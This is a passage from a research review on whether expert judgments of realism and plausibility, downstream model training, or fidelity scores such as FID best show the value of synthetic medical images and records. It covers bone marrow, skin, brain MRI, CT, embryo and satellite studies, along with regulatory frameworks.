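The criteria for plausibility depend on the cell type. For example, a band neutrophil has a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, while a segmented neutrophil's nucleus has several lobes. To save time, the pathologist gave only a yes-or-no verdict and rejected any image that violated even one criterion. The pathologist judged 62% of all the images implausible, and 86% of those showing basophils, a type of white blood cell.

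Sun and colleagues next trained a reward model, a network that predicts the pathologist's verdict on a new image. Its training data included the 3,936 verdicts and real images with randomly reassigned cell types, which counted as implausible whenever the new type was wrong. The network could therefore learn to reject both badly drawn cells and well-drawn cells of the wrong type.

Finally, they trained the generator further by minimising

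L(θ) = E_syn[−r(x, c) · log p_θ(x | c)] + β · E_real[−log p_θ(x | c)]

Here p_θ(x | c) is the probability that the generator, with parameters θ, produces image x for cell type c, and r is the predicted plausibility of that image. The paper codes implausible images as 1, so r needs the opposite coding for the formula to work as intended. The first term averages over synthetic images and makes the generator more likely to produce those that the pathologist would probably accept. The second term averages over real images and keeps the generator close to them, and β sets the strength of this constraint.

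A pathologist judged 400 new images from each version of the generator and rated 21% of those from before this training plausible, compared with 75% of those from after it. Some of that rise is expected, because the generator was trained to satisfy a pathologist. The 21% is also odd, because 38% of the original generator's images had passed in the first round. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the standard probably became stricter between rounds.

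The downstream test was more independent. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on either real images or an equal number of synthetic ones, then tested them on the 512 held-back real images. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a type's cells the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that type.

| Training images | F1 on real cells |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.3 |
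| Synthetic, automated feedback | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's verdicts only | 71.8 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's verdicts and relabelled real images | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

The full method closed about four fifths of the gap between synthetic and real data. It also raised coverage from 57% to 85%, although nobody had asked the pathologist about variety. Coverage here means the share of real images that have a close synthetic counterpart. Using only a tenth of the verdicts, about 390, still improved the classifier noticeably.

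The automated feedback, which came from a classifier that checked whether each image matched its cell type, added only three points. This suggests that the pathologist's verdicts contained information missing from the labels. But the automated version also used a different training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. In a separate experiment, the generator learned from the pathologist's annotations to produce band and segmented neutrophils separately, which the original labels did not distinguish. The distinction matters clinically because a high share of band neutrophils can be a sign of acute infection.

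This is good evidence that expert judgments of plausibility can help identify more useful training data. However, it comes from one kind of image, and it relies on downstream performance to show that the judgments were useful.

### Dermatologists' checklists

A successor to this method needs far less of the expert's time. In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a dermatologist design a checklist for each of 20 skin diseases, covering location, type of lesion, shape and size, colour, and texture. Their generator turned a real photograph of one disease into two pictures of another. GPT-4o, a model that can process images, checked both against the list, and the researchers trained the generator to favour the one that met more criteria. The training used 1,024 pairs of images, and the experts supervised instead of scoring each image.

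Medical experts then checked 200 images from each version of the generator. The share that met at least three of the five criteria rose from 18.5% before the feedback to 55.5% after it. A small classifier trained only on real photographs was 29.3% accurate. Adding images from the generator before feedback raised its accuracy to 31.5%, and using images from the improved generator instead raised it to 38.3%. When the dermatologist's checklist gave only a one-sentence description of each disease, accuracy was 32.8%, so much of the benefit depended on the detail the expert supplied.

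The gain was less convincing on a second set of skin photographs. Accuracy rose from 23.1% to 29.4%, but F1 rose only from 10.9 to 12.2.

### Medical records that predict well and fail other checks

With medical records, expert knowledge may matter most in deciding what to check. In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) trained four generators on the records of 50,000 simulated adults at risk of heart disease. A program had created these adults from a hand-written causal graph (a diagram of which variables influence which) based on Australian health statistics. Kuo and colleagues therefore knew the true structure of the data, which nobody knows for real patients.

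All four generators reproduced the overall distribution of each variable. Kuo and colleagues then fitted a standard risk model to each synthetic set and tested its calibration, or how well its predicted risks matched the observed ones, on the original records. They measured how far the slope of observed against predicted risk was from its ideal value of 1. For the best synthetic set, from a GAN, the slope was off by 0.048, slightly better than the 0.065 for a model fitted to the original records. A developer who ran only these checks would have approved the data.

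An epidemiologist would also want to know whether the model works for both rich and poor. The GAN's data gave a good overall result, but when Kuo and colleagues divided the population into fifths by social disadvantage, the slope was off by 0.15 to 0.35 across the groups, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the original data.

They also ran an algorithm that infers causal links from data. Typically, more than half the links it found in the synthetic records were absent from the reference graph. In the original design, age and disadvantage influence other variables and nothing influences them, but the algorithm did not recover both facts from any synthetic set. A researcher who used such records to study the causes of heart disease could easily infer causes that do not exist.

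Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and Ramirez‐Lopez generated synthetic records from those of nearly a million people with diabetes in Andalusia. Models trained on the synthetic records predicted kidney disease about as well as models trained on the real ones, but separate checks for men and women revealed inconsistencies that standard measures had missed.

These studies support a kind of expert review in which experts choose the checks and a computer can run them. False causal links and poor coverage are hard to notice when reading records one at a time. A defender of the downstream view could fairly count calibration within subgroups as a more detailed downstream test. The causal check is harder to count as one, since a model can predict well from links that run in the wrong direction.

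### Cost, disagreement and small panels

Expert time is expensive, but reviewing a random sample takes little of it. Wong's radiologists spent about 30 seconds diagnosing each X-ray. At that rate, reviewing all 10,000 of the supplier's scans would take 83 hours, while a random sample of 150 would take 75 minutes. The pathology and dermatology studies also show that a few hundred verdicts or a set of good checklists can influence many more images than an expert could inspect.

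Relying on a general-purpose model for the whole review is riskier. In *GazeVaLM*, six models took the same visual Turing test as the radiologists and scored between 50% and 72%, while the radiologists scored 80%. The models tested included GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models have since replaced them, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison before relying on these scores.

Experts also disagree. Alblwi, Wang and colleagues, in *Reliable or Risky?*, asked three radiologists to classify 41 breast ultrasound images, 31 of them synthetic, as normal, benign or malignant. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

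κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Any two radiologists gave the same answer about 68% of the time on the malignant images, much the same as on the full set, but kappa was only 0.08 for the malignant images, compared with 0.42 for the full set. When nearly all the cases are of one kind, readers will often agree by chance, and kappa falls even if they agree just as often overall. Here the implied chance agreement was 65% for the malignant images and 44% for the full set.

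The disagreement was still substantial, but the synthetic images did not cause it, since kappa was slightly lower for the ten real images, at 0.37. Downstream tests have the same weakness when experts label the test cases. Pooling expert judgments helps in both situations. In Alblwi's study, individual radiologists had a recall of 0.71 to 0.78, and their majority vote reached 0.83.

Small panels are a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues had two readers, Wang's X-ray study had four, and Sun's generator learned from the verdicts of one pathologist. A panel this small may approve a dataset because its readers were lenient or inexperienced, or because they all overlooked the same fault. Panel size matters much less when a reviewer rejects an image for a stated reason. One radiologist is enough to report that an artery stops halfway across a lung, because any colleague can open the same image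 and check.

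## The case for combining expert review with downstream tests

People who favor combining expert review with downstream tests think that experts can spot errors the tests miss, and that the tests can measure gains experts cannot predict. How much each method should count depends on what the data is for.

Synthetic images of bowel polyps are a good example. Rizkala, Di Stefano and Hassan (2026), in *And Artificial Intelligence Created the Polyps…*, discuss a study in which 53 endoscopists sorted 40 images, half of them synthetic, and were right 73% of the time. The images were meant for teaching doctors. Rizkala and colleagues consider realism necessary for that purpose but not sufficient, because studying the images must also make trainees better at diagnosing real polyps. They argue that training an AI system on the images would require far stricter checks for a skewed mix of cases and for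 artefacts that the system might learn. However, SynthSeg did well without realistic images, so a set that is useless for teaching could still be good for training an AI system. The polyp generator also could not reliably produce the rare and subtle lesions that doctors most often miss, which is a weakness for both uses.

### Veto, filter and score

Experts can review synthetic data in three ways. They can veto examples that contain a definite error, such as a "tumour" label on a scan without a tumour. They can filter the data, keeping only the best examples for training. They can also give scores, which a developer averages to rank datasets or generators.

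A downstream test can directly check whether an expert's filtering helps. The hospital trains one classifier on the scans that the radiologist kept and another on the same number of scans drawn at random from the supplier's 10,000. If the first classifier performs no better than the second, the filtering has not helped.

Checking a quality score requires several generators. The developer trains a model on the output of each and sees whether the generators with better scores produce better models. *medigan*, a library of pretrained generators for medical images, makes such comparisons easier, and its developers point out that the comparisons can be used to evaluate the quality measure itself. Comparing only a few generators gives weak evidence, because a score unrelated to model performance would still have a 1 in 24 chance of putting four generators in exactly the right order.

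Scores also need to be reproducible. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies try out ways of testing medical AI. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a case in which Philips used a language model to write synthetic radiology reports for testing software. Two radiologists compared 20 of them with the real reports they came from, and rated both. The two radiologists' ratings did not correlate significantly with each other, except on the professionalism of the language in the real reports, where the correlation was negative (−0.52). Twenty reports may be too few to detect agreement, and MHRA also suggests that the radiologists needed more training in using the scales. Even so, a developer could not have relied on these ratings to rank generators.

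A veto is the hardest of the three to check with a downstream test. If removing the vetoed scans improves the classifier, the veto helped. If nothing changes, the veto may still have been right, because the test can miss real errors, as it did with the 200 tumours in an impossible place. A second expert's review of the same scans is a better check.

### How accurate a filter has to be

Experts make mistakes, so a developer needs to know how many a filter can make before it stops being useful. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked this out for an idealised case. (Model collapse is the loss of performance that can follow when models train on generated data.)

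In their setting, every case belongs to one of two equally common classes. The cases follow the real distribution, but a model supplies the labels and gets a share p of them wrong. A filter keeps each correctly labelled example with probability φ and each wrongly labelled one with probability ψ, and decides on each example independently. A simple linear classifier then trains on what is left. Feng and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows without limit, the result depends on a breakdown point:

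p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering, the classifier becomes as good as the best possible one, as it would with clean labels. This happens when p is below p*, which is equivalent to (1 − p)φ > pψ. If p is above p*, wrong labels outnumber correct ones and the classifier learns the exact opposite of the truth.

Suppose a radiologist keeps 90% of correctly labelled scans and 30% of wrongly labelled ones. The breakdown point is 1 / (1 + 0.3/0.9), or 0.75. If the generator mislabels 600 of every 1,000 scans, the radiologist keeps 360 of the 400 with correct labels and 180 of the 600 with wrong labels. A third of the remaining labels are wrong, but with enough scans the classifier would still learn the right rule. Without a filter, the breakdown point is 0.5, so the classifier would not learn the right rule from the same data. If the generator mislabels 800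 of every 1,000 scans, the radiologist keeps 180 with correct labels and 240 with wrong labels, so the classifier would fail even with filtering.

The breakdown point depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ. A much stricter radiologist who kept 9% of the correct scans and 3% of the wrong ones would leave it unchanged, but the hospital would have to start with ten times as many scans to keep the same number.

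In practice, strictness could also reduce coverage. The theory describes a filter by two numbers and does not account for which correct examples the filter discards, so a radiologist who kept only textbook tumours could have an excellent ratio and still leave the classifier unable to recognise unusual ones. The theory also assumes that only the labels are synthetic, so it does not cover a generator that draws the anatomy badly.

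Real datasets are also finite. When Feng and colleagues simulated finite datasets, a classifier trained on perfectly filtered data did as well as one trained on clean data at every size they tried. With one weaker filter, the classifier did best at about 10,000 examples and got worse with more.

They also tested the idea on a neural network that computes eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. This task is convenient because a program can check every answer. The generator's answers were within 1% of the truth only about 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close 60% of the time, but it often failed to identify a good one. Its top-ranked candidate was that close only 19% of the time.

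New models trained on the generator's unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had learned from. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy, but even a fairly poor filter can be useful. With 10 million examples, a new model overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.65, which for the filters in this experiment means keeping every correct answer and just over half of the wrong ones.

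### Judging a filter by the model it yields

A second experiment shows how hard it is to pick a good filter by reputation. Feng and colleagues trained the language model Llama-2 to summarise news articles, had it write summaries for a large collection of them, and compared several ways of choosing which summaries to train a new model on. One filter was a version of Llama-3 that wrote better summaries than Llama-2 did, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. When Llama-2 filtered its own summaries by keeping the ones it could predict best, the new model outperformed the Llama-2 model that wrote them.

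The best filter compared each synthetic summary with one written by a person. A model trained on the eighth of the synthetic summaries that it ranked highest was better than a model trained on all the human summaries. Developers can rarely use such a filter because it requires human-written summaries, and developers who already have those have less need for synthetic ones.

Llama-3 was better at the task but worse at choosing training data for it. The same could be true of people, so a hospital's best diagnostician may not be the best person to filter its training data. The hospital should train a separate classifier on the examples each candidate keeps and compare the results.

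If that costs too much, the hospital can estimate p* first. It mixes real scans into the pile, some with correct labels and some with deliberately wrong ones, and counts how many of each the reviewer keeps. In Feng's experiments, filters with a higher p* consistently produced better models. Philips similarly used planted errors to test an automated judge in the Airlock, swapping left and right or one organ for another in radiology reports.

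### What official bodies ask for

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have developed a scorecard for synthetic medical data. Zamzmi and colleagues proposed its seven criteria, and Kahaki and colleagues released software for it in 2026. The software computes the first five criteria, but people with domain knowledge still have to make the choices in the last column.

| Criterion | What it covers | How the software handles it | Where experts come in |
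|---|---|---|---|
| Congruence | Match between the synthetic and real distributions | Computes it | Choosing features that matter clinically |
| Coverage | Variety compared with patient data | Computes it | Choosing features that matter clinically |
| Constraint | Respect for anatomical, clinical and other known limits | Computes the share of examples that break at least one rule | Writing the rules |
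| Completeness | Presence of the details the task needs | Computes the share of missing fields | Deciding which fields the task needs |
| Consistency | Stable quality across patient groups and over time | Computes differences between groups | Choosing the groups |
| Comprehension | Clear documentation of how the data came about | Records a qualitative assessment | Judging the documentation |
| Compliance | Privacy, file formats and regulations | Leaves it to the data provider | Legal and privacy review |

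Zamzmi and colleagues' scorecard has two sections beyond the seven criteria, one for performance on a specific task and one for reader studies and the failures they reveal. A developer who reported only the seven criteria would not have to train a model or have experts look through the images.

The constraint score in particular is no substitute for a radiologist. The software counts how often a synthetic image's features fall outside the range found in real images. This catches a scan that is far too bright, but could miss a tumour in an impossible place if its size, texture and brightness were normal. Kahaki and colleagues are still studying how the scores relate to downstream performance. They set no fixed pass marks because the meaning of a score depends on the use. They also say their findings are not necessarily the FDA's official position.

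In the UK, the MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, convened experts to consider medical AI devices that rely on synthetic data. Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) set out the group's thinking in *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*, mainly for tables of patient data rather than images. They first consider the device's purpose and how much harm a wrong answer could do, and say that reliance on synthetic data should generally fall as the risk rises. When a manufacturer has used synthetic data to enlarge a real dataset, they ask whether the manufacturer has validated the result with both real data and human expert review. They state that the document is not official guidance.

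The binding law in Great Britain is more general. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require a product's benefits to outweigh its known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and require manufacturers to monitor devices already on the market. Reich and colleagues suggest extra monitoring for devices developed with synthetic data. According to MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), the Airlock's findings, which are not rules either, go to a national commission that advises the agency on a future framework.

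Other official work is also unfinished or non-binding. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, is labelled "nonbinding" and "not for implementation". In the European Union, Jiang, Domingues and Mendes (2025), in *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS*, found neither a legal definition of synthetic data nor standard measures of its quality. Annex 22, the EU's planned guidance on AI in the manufacture of medicines, was still a draft when Drapeau (2026) described it in August 2026 in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. The draft requires manufacturers to prove that their test data is independent, which would help with downstream testing, but it covers drug factories rather than diagnostic devices.

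### When the two methods disagree

Critics can object that using both methods leaves no rule for deciding when they disagree. Suppose the radiologist rejects the supplier's scans, but adding them improves the classifier. People could then cite whichever result supports the choice they already prefer. Adding more measures could make this worse. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a 2026 review, cites a comparison across 30 health datasets in which the choice of measure significantly affected the conclusions.

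Numerical limits are one way to set a rule for accepting synthetic data. In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) propose limits for tables of patient data, such as a difference of at most 10% from the real distribution and a drop in sensitivity of at most 5% for under-represented groups. The sensitivity limit is a downstream test and makes sense for most medical classifiers. The distribution limit is harder to defend as a general rule, since a similar limit for images would have ruled out SynthSeg's deliberately unrealistic scans.

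A better reply is to decide in advance which method settles which kind of dispute. The hospital could adopt these rules:

- If the radiologist objects only that the scans look synthetic, the downstream test decides.
- If the radiologist identifies a definite error, the hospital corrects or removes the affected scans and trains again. If the gain remains, there is nothing left to argue about. If it disappears, and removing the same number of other scans does not have this effect, the test set may share the error.
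- If the radiologist approves the scans but the classifier does not improve, the hospital leaves them out of training. They may still be useful for teaching.
- If the test set has no cases of the kind that worries the radiologist, a good result cannot overrule the objection. The hospital has to find such cases or do without the disputed scans.

These rules would settle many disputes, but applying them requires someone to tell a definite error from a harmless oddity. With SynthSeg's strange brightness values, that takes some knowledge of the training method. The rules also don't cover data that clearly helps but has a fault nobody can remove. The hospital then has to weigh the tumours it would find against the harm the fault might do, and neither the radiologist's review nor the test result is enough to decide that.

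## Whether images that look real train better models

*Infinite Brain MR Images* (Han, Rundo and colleagues, 2019) tested synthetic brain scans on both a physician and a tumour detector. The researchers used single MRI slices from patients with high-grade glioma, an aggressive brain cancer, to train one GAN to produce slices with a tumour and another to produce slices without. They removed the most unrealistic results by hand, then showed the physician 100 of the remaining images mixed with 100 real slices.

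The synthetic slices failed as imitations of real scans, since the physician recognised 99 of the 100. The physician also called 42 of the real slices synthetic, but d′ was still about 2.5, compared with 1.7 for Wong's radiologists on chest X-rays.

For the training test, Han and colleagues added different images to 8,889 real ones and measured how well the detector did on real slices from other patients.

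| Added to the real training images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.06% | 85.27% | 97.04% |
| 200,000 images from ordinary augmentation | 90.70% | 88.70% | 93.62% |
| 200,000 synthetic images | 62.02% | 99.94% | 6.84% |
| Both | 91.08% | 86.60% | 97.60% |

When only synthetic images were added, the detector classified almost everything as a tumour. Han and colleagues think it had learned to treat odd-looking features as signs of disease. Alternatively, each GAN may have left its own faint marks, which the detector could have used to sort the synthetic slices by the GAN that made them. That would not have helped with real slices, which made up only about one in 23 training images. When altered copies of real slices were added as well, about half the training images were real slices or altered copies, so the detector had to learn what actual tumours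 look like.

The gain in the last row is tiny. It comes to ten images out of 2,657, and it hides a trade. Compared with ordinary augmentation alone, the detector missed about 33 more tumour slices and raised about 43 fewer false alarms. A hospital worried mainly about missed tumours would do better without the synthetic images. The test set also held only 22 patients, according to the paper, and slices from one patient look alike, so one or two people could account for the whole difference. (The true number may be 44, the figure given for the validation set, because 22 patients could have supplied at most 2,222 of the slices used.)

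For studies like this one, the expert view predicts that images experts reject will train worse models. The downstream view predicts that how real an image looks will be a poor guide to how useful it is for training. The combined view predicts that definite errors will make models worse but that an artificial look often won't.

This study best supports the downstream view, because no single verdict on the images could have predicted both a 28-point loss and a small gain. But the physician also found a more specific fault when asked which slices showed a tumour: 13 of the 50 synthetic tumour slices appeared to have none, compared with 5 of the 50 real ones. Synthetic slices without a visible tumour may partly explain why sensitivity fell.

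### Discarding the images that looked odd

The same group then tested whether human judgment could improve the training set. About a quarter of the GANs' output lacked clear tumour or non-tumour features, or had faults such as grey contours. In *Combining Noise-to-Image and Image-to-Image GANs* (Han, Rundo and colleagues, 2019), a program sorted the synthetic images into 200 groups of similar ones, and the researchers removed the groups that looked weird. They trained one detector with 200,000 images from the remaining groups and another with 200,000 from the unfiltered output. Using the same number of images made this a fair test of the filter.

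| Detector | No synthetic images | Odd images discarded | Odd images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet photographs | 93.14% | 93.94% | 94.83% |
| Trained from scratch | 86.33% | 86.19% | 80.67% |

Discarding the odd images raised the accuracy of the detector trained from scratch by 5.5 points, but only back to its level with no synthetic images. Discarding them lowered the pretrained detector's accuracy by 0.9 points. One plausible reason is that a pretrained network can already recognise edges and textures, so odd images are less likely to harm its training.

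The 0.9-point difference is only 20 slices, and the paper gives no significance test for this comparison. The result for the pretrained detector with the odd images also calls for some caution, because its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity all match, to two decimals, those of a detector trained with 400,000 images from ordinary augmentation. That could be a coincidence or a copying error. The group also did not test the filter in combination with ordinary augmentation, which gave the best detectors.

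Even so, the experiment supports combining expert judgment with downstream tests. People could identify the images likely to do harm, but a downstream test was needed to show which detector those images would affect.

The follow-up also tried to make the synthetic slices more realistic by passing them through a second network that adjusts texture and shape to match real scans. This made them easier to spot. The physician recognised 86% of the unrefined images, 96% of those refined with a network called MUNIT and 99% of those refined with another called SimGAN. Overall sorting accuracy still fell slightly, from 79.5% to 77% with MUNIT and 76% with SimGAN, because the physician also grew more suspicious of the real slices. The fall is therefore not evidence that refinement worked. Correcting for the bias gives a d′ of 1.7 for the unrefined images, 2.0 for MUNIT and 2.4 for SimGAN.

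The refined images were no less useful for training. Combined with ordinary augmentation, they gave slightly higher accuracy than unrefined ones in three of four comparisons, though none of the differences was significant. Han and colleagues suggest that refinement added slight artefacts that a person notices but don't affect the detector.

Their headline result is a rise in sensitivity from 93.67% with ordinary augmentation to 97.48% with MUNIT's images added, but the first figure comes from a pretrained detector and the second from one trained from scratch. Adding the images raised the pretrained detector's sensitivity from 93.67% to 95.45% (p = 0.074) and that of the detector trained from scratch from 89.94% to 97.48%. The gain without pretraining is large, but unrefined synthetic images had already brought that detector to 94.16%, so refinement accounts for less than half of the gain.

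The training recipe probably caused most of the earlier collapse to 62%. By the follow-up, Han and colleagues had changed the detector's final layers and its training settings, because synthetic images made the original version unstable. With synthetic images as the only addition, the new version reached 93.94%. The images had also changed a little, which may account for some of the improvement.

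### Embryos, CT scans and satellite images

Fertility clinics grade five-day-old embryos by how far they have expanded and by the quality of two groups of cells. Narahari, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading*, trained diffusion models to produce images of embryos of a requested grade. Four embryologists told real images from synthetic ones with 59% to 64% accuracy, depending on the model, which the paper describes as only slightly better than guessing. They also agreed with the assigned grade more often for synthetic embryos than for real ones (68% versus 47% for expansion). The synthetic images were therefore fairly realistic and plausible examples of their grades, although they may have been unusually typical ones.

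The synthetic images also improved a classifier. Trained on 4,000 real images, it graded expansion correctly 60.4% of the time. Adding 20,000 synthetic images raised this to between 70% and 72%. Its grading of the other two features also improved.

The expert view predicts this result, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The generators had learned from 85,716 real images from the same clinic and year, about 21 times as many as the classifier was trained on. The synthetic images may have indirectly given the classifier more real data, and Narahari and colleagues did not train a classifier on all the real images for comparison. The test images also came from that clinic and year, so the generators may have been trained on some of them. Each classifier also made 100 passes through its training set, so the one with 24,000 images received six times as many updates.

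A replacement test avoids the last problem because the training set stays the same size. When synthetic images replaced a fifth of the real ones, accuracy on expansion fell by one to two and a half points, even though the embryologists could barely tell the synthetic images from real ones.

In *Enhancing Privacy*, Ferreira, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied whether hospitals could share synthetic scans instead of private ones. They trained segmentation networks on synthetic scans alone and tested them on scans of real patients. On MRI scans of brain tumours, networks trained on the best synthetic set had a Dice score of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for those trained on real data. On CT scans of head and neck tumours, the scores were 0.06 with the best synthetic set and 0.55 with real data.

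Five radiologists rated the realism of the CT scans. They distinguished real from synthetic scans much better when they could scroll through a whole scan than when they saw a single slice. They also agreed with each other more (Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 versus 0.30). Single-slice tests like those in the brain MRI studies may therefore make synthetic scans seem more realistic than they are.

The radiologists pointed to low contrast, faint blood vessels and mismatched anatomy. But a different fault, overly sharp borders on the synthetic tumours, appears to have ruined the training. The network learned to look for sharp borders, so its early layers discarded real tumours of this kind, which blend into the surrounding tissue. Ferreira and colleagues traced the problem by examining what those layers responded to.

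A radiologist who rejected the synthetic CT scans would have been right about tumours but wrong about some of the bones. Networks trained on the synthetic scans scored 0.92 on the jaws and 0.91 on the spine, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for networks trained on real ones. They did worse on a harder set that included the skull, ribs and collarbones, scoring 0.70 compared with 0.91. An exaggerated border does less harm for bones than for tumours because bone is also bright and sharply bounded in real scans.

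The largest group of raters, 88 people, scored satellite images for realism from 1 to 5 in *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (Çağlar and Temizel, 2026). Çağlar and Temizel do not say whether any of the raters had worked with satellite images, so the scores are better read as lay opinion than as expert review. The researchers also trained networks to divide images of Türkiye into seven types of land cover.

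| Training images | Mean realism | FID | F1 on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.54 | 2.1 | 76.5 |
| StyleGAN3 | 3.43 | 16.9 | 73.2 |
| StyleGAN3, subset chosen for variety | 3.28 | 16.7 | 74.8 |
| U-Net GAN | 2.96 | 72.2 | 54.3 |
| Real and StyleGAN3 | 3.49 | 12.1 | 77.7 |
| Real and U-Net GAN | 3.25 | 21.3 | 77.6 |

When each set was used alone, realism was a fair guide. The least realistic set was by far the worst, and the ratings got only the two StyleGAN3 sets in the wrong order. When the researchers added synthetic images to real ones, realism made no difference. The U-Net GAN's images raised F1 by 1.1 points and StyleGAN3's by 1.2. (The realism scores for the mixed sets equal the simple averages of their parts, so they are not separate evidence.)

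Another comparison, which Çağlar and Temizel offer as evidence that realism misleads, has no bearing on whether realistic training images work better. People rated images of South Korea as more realistic than images of California and Nevada (3.42 to 3.09), yet segmentation was worse on the Korean images (58.3 to 66.2). Both sets consist of real images, and they were used only to test networks trained on images of Europe, so the Korean result is an example of distribution shift.

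The ratings also depended on what people were asked. When they saw the outputs of three generators beside the land-cover map that each was meant to follow, they most often preferred a diffusion model trained on Turkish images, but the same model received the lowest realism score, 2.51, when they rated single images without the map. Matching a map is closer to plausibility than to realism, and it is probably more useful to ask about for segmentation.

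### Why looks and training value come apart

| Study | What people saw | What training showed | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, brain MRI | Physician recognised 99 of 100 synthetic images | Accuracy 90.70% without them, 91.08% with them | Downstream, weakly |
| Han and colleagues, refined images | Recognition rose from 86% to 96% with MUNIT | Accuracy 96.17% before, 96.70% after (pretrained) | Downstream, weakly |
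| Han and colleagues, odd images discarded | Researchers removed images that looked weird | Accuracy up 5.5 points from scratch, down 0.9 pretrained | Combined |
| Narahari and colleagues, embryos | 59% to 64% sorting accuracy | Large gain when added, small loss when replacing real images | Expert, with doubts about the size of the gain |
| Ferreira and colleagues, CT | Radiologists could tell whole scans apart | Dice 0.06 for tumours, 0.92 for jaws | Combined |
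| Çağlar and Temizel, satellite images | Realism 3.43 for StyleGAN3, 2.96 for U-Net GAN | F1 73.2 and 54.3 alone, 77.7 and 77.6 with real images | Expert for replacement, downstream for augmentation |

Part of the explanation is coverage. The StyleGAN3 subset had a third as many images as the full set, and people found it less realistic, but its variety made it better for training. In Ferreira's study, the MRI scans from the GAN varied less than real scans, with an average similarity of 0.86 compared with 0.72. A network trained on them reached a Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.83 for the best diffusion model.

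How much an artefact matters depends on how it is linked to the label, which can have little to do with how visible it is. Suppose every synthetic scan has a grey smudge in the corner. Any radiologist will spot it, but it doesn't help a classifier tell tumours from healthy tissue, so the classifier is unlikely to rely on it. If only the tumour scans have the smudge, the classifier will use it as a shortcut and fail on real patients. The sharp tumour borders in the CT scans were linked to the label in this way. To catch such faults, a reviewer should compare synthetic tumour scans with synthetic healthy ones, as well as with real scans.

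The third reason is saturation. Once real images and ordinary augmentation have taught a model most of what it can learn, one synthetic set can do little better than another. Models trained only on images from the two satellite generators scored 19 points apart, but the gap was 0.1 when those images were added to 80,000 real ones. This weakens some of the evidence for the downstream view, because if a good synthetic set and a bad one both add about a point, the experiment could hardly have shown that looks matter, even if they do. Replacement studies are more sensitive, and their results supported human judgment more in the satellite and CT tumour studies.

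Realism tests also barely distinguish between poor generators once physicians can spot nearly all of the synthetic images. A physician who recognises 99% of one generator's images as synthetic can score at most one percentage point higher on a far worse generator.

The best test of the expert view would be to have experts judge many datasets for plausibility and then train a model on each, but none of these studies did this. The closest is Sun's work on bone marrow cells, where a pathologist's plausibility judgments led to better training data.

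### Whether fidelity scores can replace either test

Expert review and repeated training both take time, so developers would like an automatic score to replace one of them. FID can predict experts' judgments reasonably well. Woodland, Castelo and colleagues, in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, trained 16 GANs, four on each of four kinds of medical image, and had five specialists with medical degrees judge the results. They calculated Fréchet distances with eleven networks rather than only the usual Inception-v3. Seven were trained on ImageNet photographs and four on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million medical scans.

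The medical networks were worse than the ImageNet networks at rating medical images. The scores based on ImageNet mostly agreed with one another and with the readers, and on chest X-rays they ranked the four GANs in the same order as a panel of radiologists. On liver scans, the medical networks gave some of the worst scores to the GAN that the readers liked best. Woodland and colleagues suggest that networks trained to find disease respond mainly to small regions and miss the quality of the whole image.

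The agreement with readers is weaker than the paper implies. It describes one correlation of 0.475 between a score and the readers' ratings as significant, but the p-value is 0.064, above the paper's own threshold of 0.05. Each GAN's rating was also based on only ten synthetic images. Nobody trained a model on the images, so the study supports using FID in place of a realism test but doesn't show whether FID predicts how useful images are for training.

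The evidence on whether FID predicts training value is mixed. FID correctly ranked the four satellite sets that were used alone, though four sets are too few to rule out luck. It did not predict the benefit of augmentation, since adding synthetic images to real ones worsened FID but improved F1. FID is also sensitive to changes that barely affect human recognition. Rotating and slightly rescaling real satellite images increased their FID from 2 to 37, while people's accuracy at recognising the same scene fell only from 97% to 94%.

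The generators in the embryo study had a setting that controls how strictly an image follows the requested grade. Raising it from 2.5 to 7.5 worsened FID from 23 to 35 for images graded on the embryo's outer layer of cells. Yet with 20,000 such images added, classifier accuracy was 82.4% at the stricter setting and 81.7% at the looser one. The difference is small, but a developer who chose by FID would have expected the opposite. Images that follow the grade more closely may look less natural but make the grades easier for the classifier to learn.

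Scores designed for medical images can also misjudge how useful synthetic scans are for training. Ferreira and colleagues compared 1,065 numerical measures of shape, brightness and texture between real and synthetic scans. For tumours, the measures agreed more closely where training succeeded. On MRI, where training worked, 668 measures agreed excellently and 32 poorly. On CT, where it failed, 98 agreed excellently and 448 poorly. For bones, 1,063 measures agreed poorly and none well, but the networks still learned to outline the jaws and spine.

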